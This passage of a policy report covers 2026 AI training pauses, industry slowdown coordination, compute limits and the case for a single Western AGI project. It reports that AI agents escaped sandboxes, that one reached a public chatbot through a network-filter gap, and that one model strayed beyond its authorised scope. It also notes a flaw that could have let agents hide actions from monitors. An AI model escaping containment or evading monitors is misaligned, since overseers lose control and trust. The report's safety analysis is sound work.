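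OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two further stops. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the large run went ahead on 28 August.

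The second pause began on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how an agent in a training run used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

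Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had escaped from badly configured test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic said on 31 August that the higher-risk environments were out of use for several weeks.

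OpenAI also held back a finished model. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, OpenAI still counted holding the model back among its precautions.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
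|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October until at least 18 November |

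All of these stops followed accidents or bad test results. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention any competitor as a reason to stop or resume. The events of 2026 therefore show that developers only weeks ahead of their rivals, or slightly behind them, will stop for a week or two when their own systems escape, but not whether a developer would use a comfortable lead for safety work.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide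 hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### Whether rivals gained

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half as long as a new model typically stays in the lead. A rival whose compute grows fourfold a year increases its compute by about 10 percent in 25 days. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's paid service for software developers, so OpenAI could keep earning money to pay for its chips.

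OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from one point behind the leader of the Artificial Analysis index in October to eight points behind in mid-November, after Google and Anthropic released new models. At that point, OpenAI still had not released GPT-6.1 Astra.

This is weak evidence that the pauses caused the loss. Google and Anthropic would probably have released their models anyway, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so Anthropic must have finished most of the model's training before OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic also took the lead despite having stopped some of its training over the summer.

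Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did. The new safeguards will also keep using compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. Even if that applied to all its compute, which it doesn't, a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up the difference in about seven weeks.

OpenAI still released some powerful systems. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, but it showed restraint by limiting access to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped OpenAI develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown.

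### From separate pauses to a joint one

In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

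OpenAI started its part in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They will examine how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The plan includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes.

These assessors could catch some of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found earlier. But to check that a company has slowed down, and not only that its models are safe, they would also need to see which experiments it was running and how fast its unreleased models were improving.

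The pauses of 2026 were also limited as a basis for cooperation because competitors can't slow down in response to a pause they don't know about. OpenAI announced the September pause five days after it began, and described the two-week August pause only after it ended. If OpenAI wanted competitors to reciprocate, it would have to announce a pause at the start and let someone confirm it.

### Who would have to agree

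If scale decides who leads, a joint slowdown needs few participants. The five large American developers and the biggest Chinese ones could agree to it. Each depends on chips and data centres that outsiders can count, and cloud companies could help with the count, since they know how many chips they rent to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Inspectors who count a developer's chips can work out the most computing it could do, but not what the chips are running. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could hide such a run among the chips that serve its customers unless inspectors could also see what each group of chips was running.

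If better algorithms decide who leads, more developers matter and their progress is harder to see. An experiment of 10¹⁹ operations takes one H100 about seven hours, and a useful result may be a few lines of code, so an inspector can't detect such work by counting chips. Methods that help only at scale are somewhat easier to monitor, because researchers need large experiments to discover how valuable they are.

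Fogelson and colleagues connect this problem to their distinction between capabilities with and without a ceiling. If developers with small budgets can eventually achieve a dangerous ability, governments may need many developers to comply or have to enforce the rules through the chips themselves, which would require "substantial new technological means and political will". If the dangerous ability keeps growing with compute, a few rich developers will stay ahead, and an agreement among them would cover most of the risk.

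Conditional promises are also less likely to take effect when there are more participants. Anthropic's promise to match safer competitors takes effect only if there is strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all of them do is 51 percent with three competitors and 11 percent with ten.

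### Why limits in FLOP wear out

A government could limit the number of operations in a training run instead of trying to measure what the finished model can do. The number of operations is easier to check, and developers can calculate it in advance. But models keep improving under a fixed limit, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

By the growth factors in the meek-models argument, better algorithms (2.8-fold), cheaper computing (1.4-fold) and higher spending (3.6-fold) together increase a leading developer's effective compute about 14-fold a year if there is no limit. A limit on spending per run removes the spending factor and leaves 3.9-fold growth. A limit in FLOP also removes the gain from cheaper computing, but still leaves 2.8-fold growth from better algorithms. A developer already at the FLOP limit would need about 27 months for each tenfold increase in effective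 compute, compared with about 10 months without a limit.

To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the limit every year by the factor by which algorithms improve. The table shows how a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall at three estimated rates of progress. The highest rate is Scher's median for reaching a capability level that somebody has already reached.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
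|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

Lowering the limit makes it apply to more developers. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If algorithms improve threefold each year and the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, a developer could get the same result for about $2 million after three years. An agreement that began with a few companies would then have to include hundreds of companies and universities.

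A limit on training compute can be a poor way to limit how useful models become. If rough estimates of the two models' training compute are right, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed it to train the more useful GPT-5.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a limit may last longer than the table suggests, because the gains that depend on scale would stop growing if training runs did. Developers would also be unable to test new methods above the limit. Nobody knows how much this would slow progress, because developers would have a strong new incentive to find methods that are effective below the limit.

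### One project or several

Governments could also merge developers so that fewer have to agree to a slowdown. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of the Western companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

The clearest benefit is that these companies would no longer race one another. Forethought doubts this benefit would be large, because teams inside one project can also compete and governments could slow a race between companies by regulating it. Companies also compete in ways that improve safety. They examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell which products are safer.

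A merger might also increase the United States' lead over China, giving it more time to be careful later. According to the estimates for the end of 2025, the five large American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a single developer's effective compute grows by that factor in about six months. The merger would provide this gain only once, and less of the combined compute would be available for research if the merged project kept serving all five companies' customers.

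China could cancel the advantage by merging its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less innovative. The loss of innovation would matter most if the lead depends on better algorithms, since five companies can try five different approaches. If politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the decisive moment, even with a larger lead.

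The effect on theft is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, so its models would probably be harder to steal. But they would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might start serious attacks earlier, before the defences were ready. Forethought thinks the merger would be more likely to stop minor thieves than China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to steal the models.

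Forethought's main objection is that the project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors, so fewer outside experts would have the knowledge and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would also work closely with the US government and have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. This would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, for example by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them.

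The project's designers could add protections, such as letting many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them, limiting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media, and requiring it to disclose what its systems can do. But the leaders of a single project could abandon these rules once they had enough power, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive. Forethought hadn't seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

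Forethought's best guess is therefore that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear and warns against being confident that a merger would be good. The case for a merger depends heavily on how China would respond, which nobody can measure in advance. Forethought favours measures that would help whether there is one project or several. Embedded assessors are a plausible example, since a single project would have no competitors to check its work.
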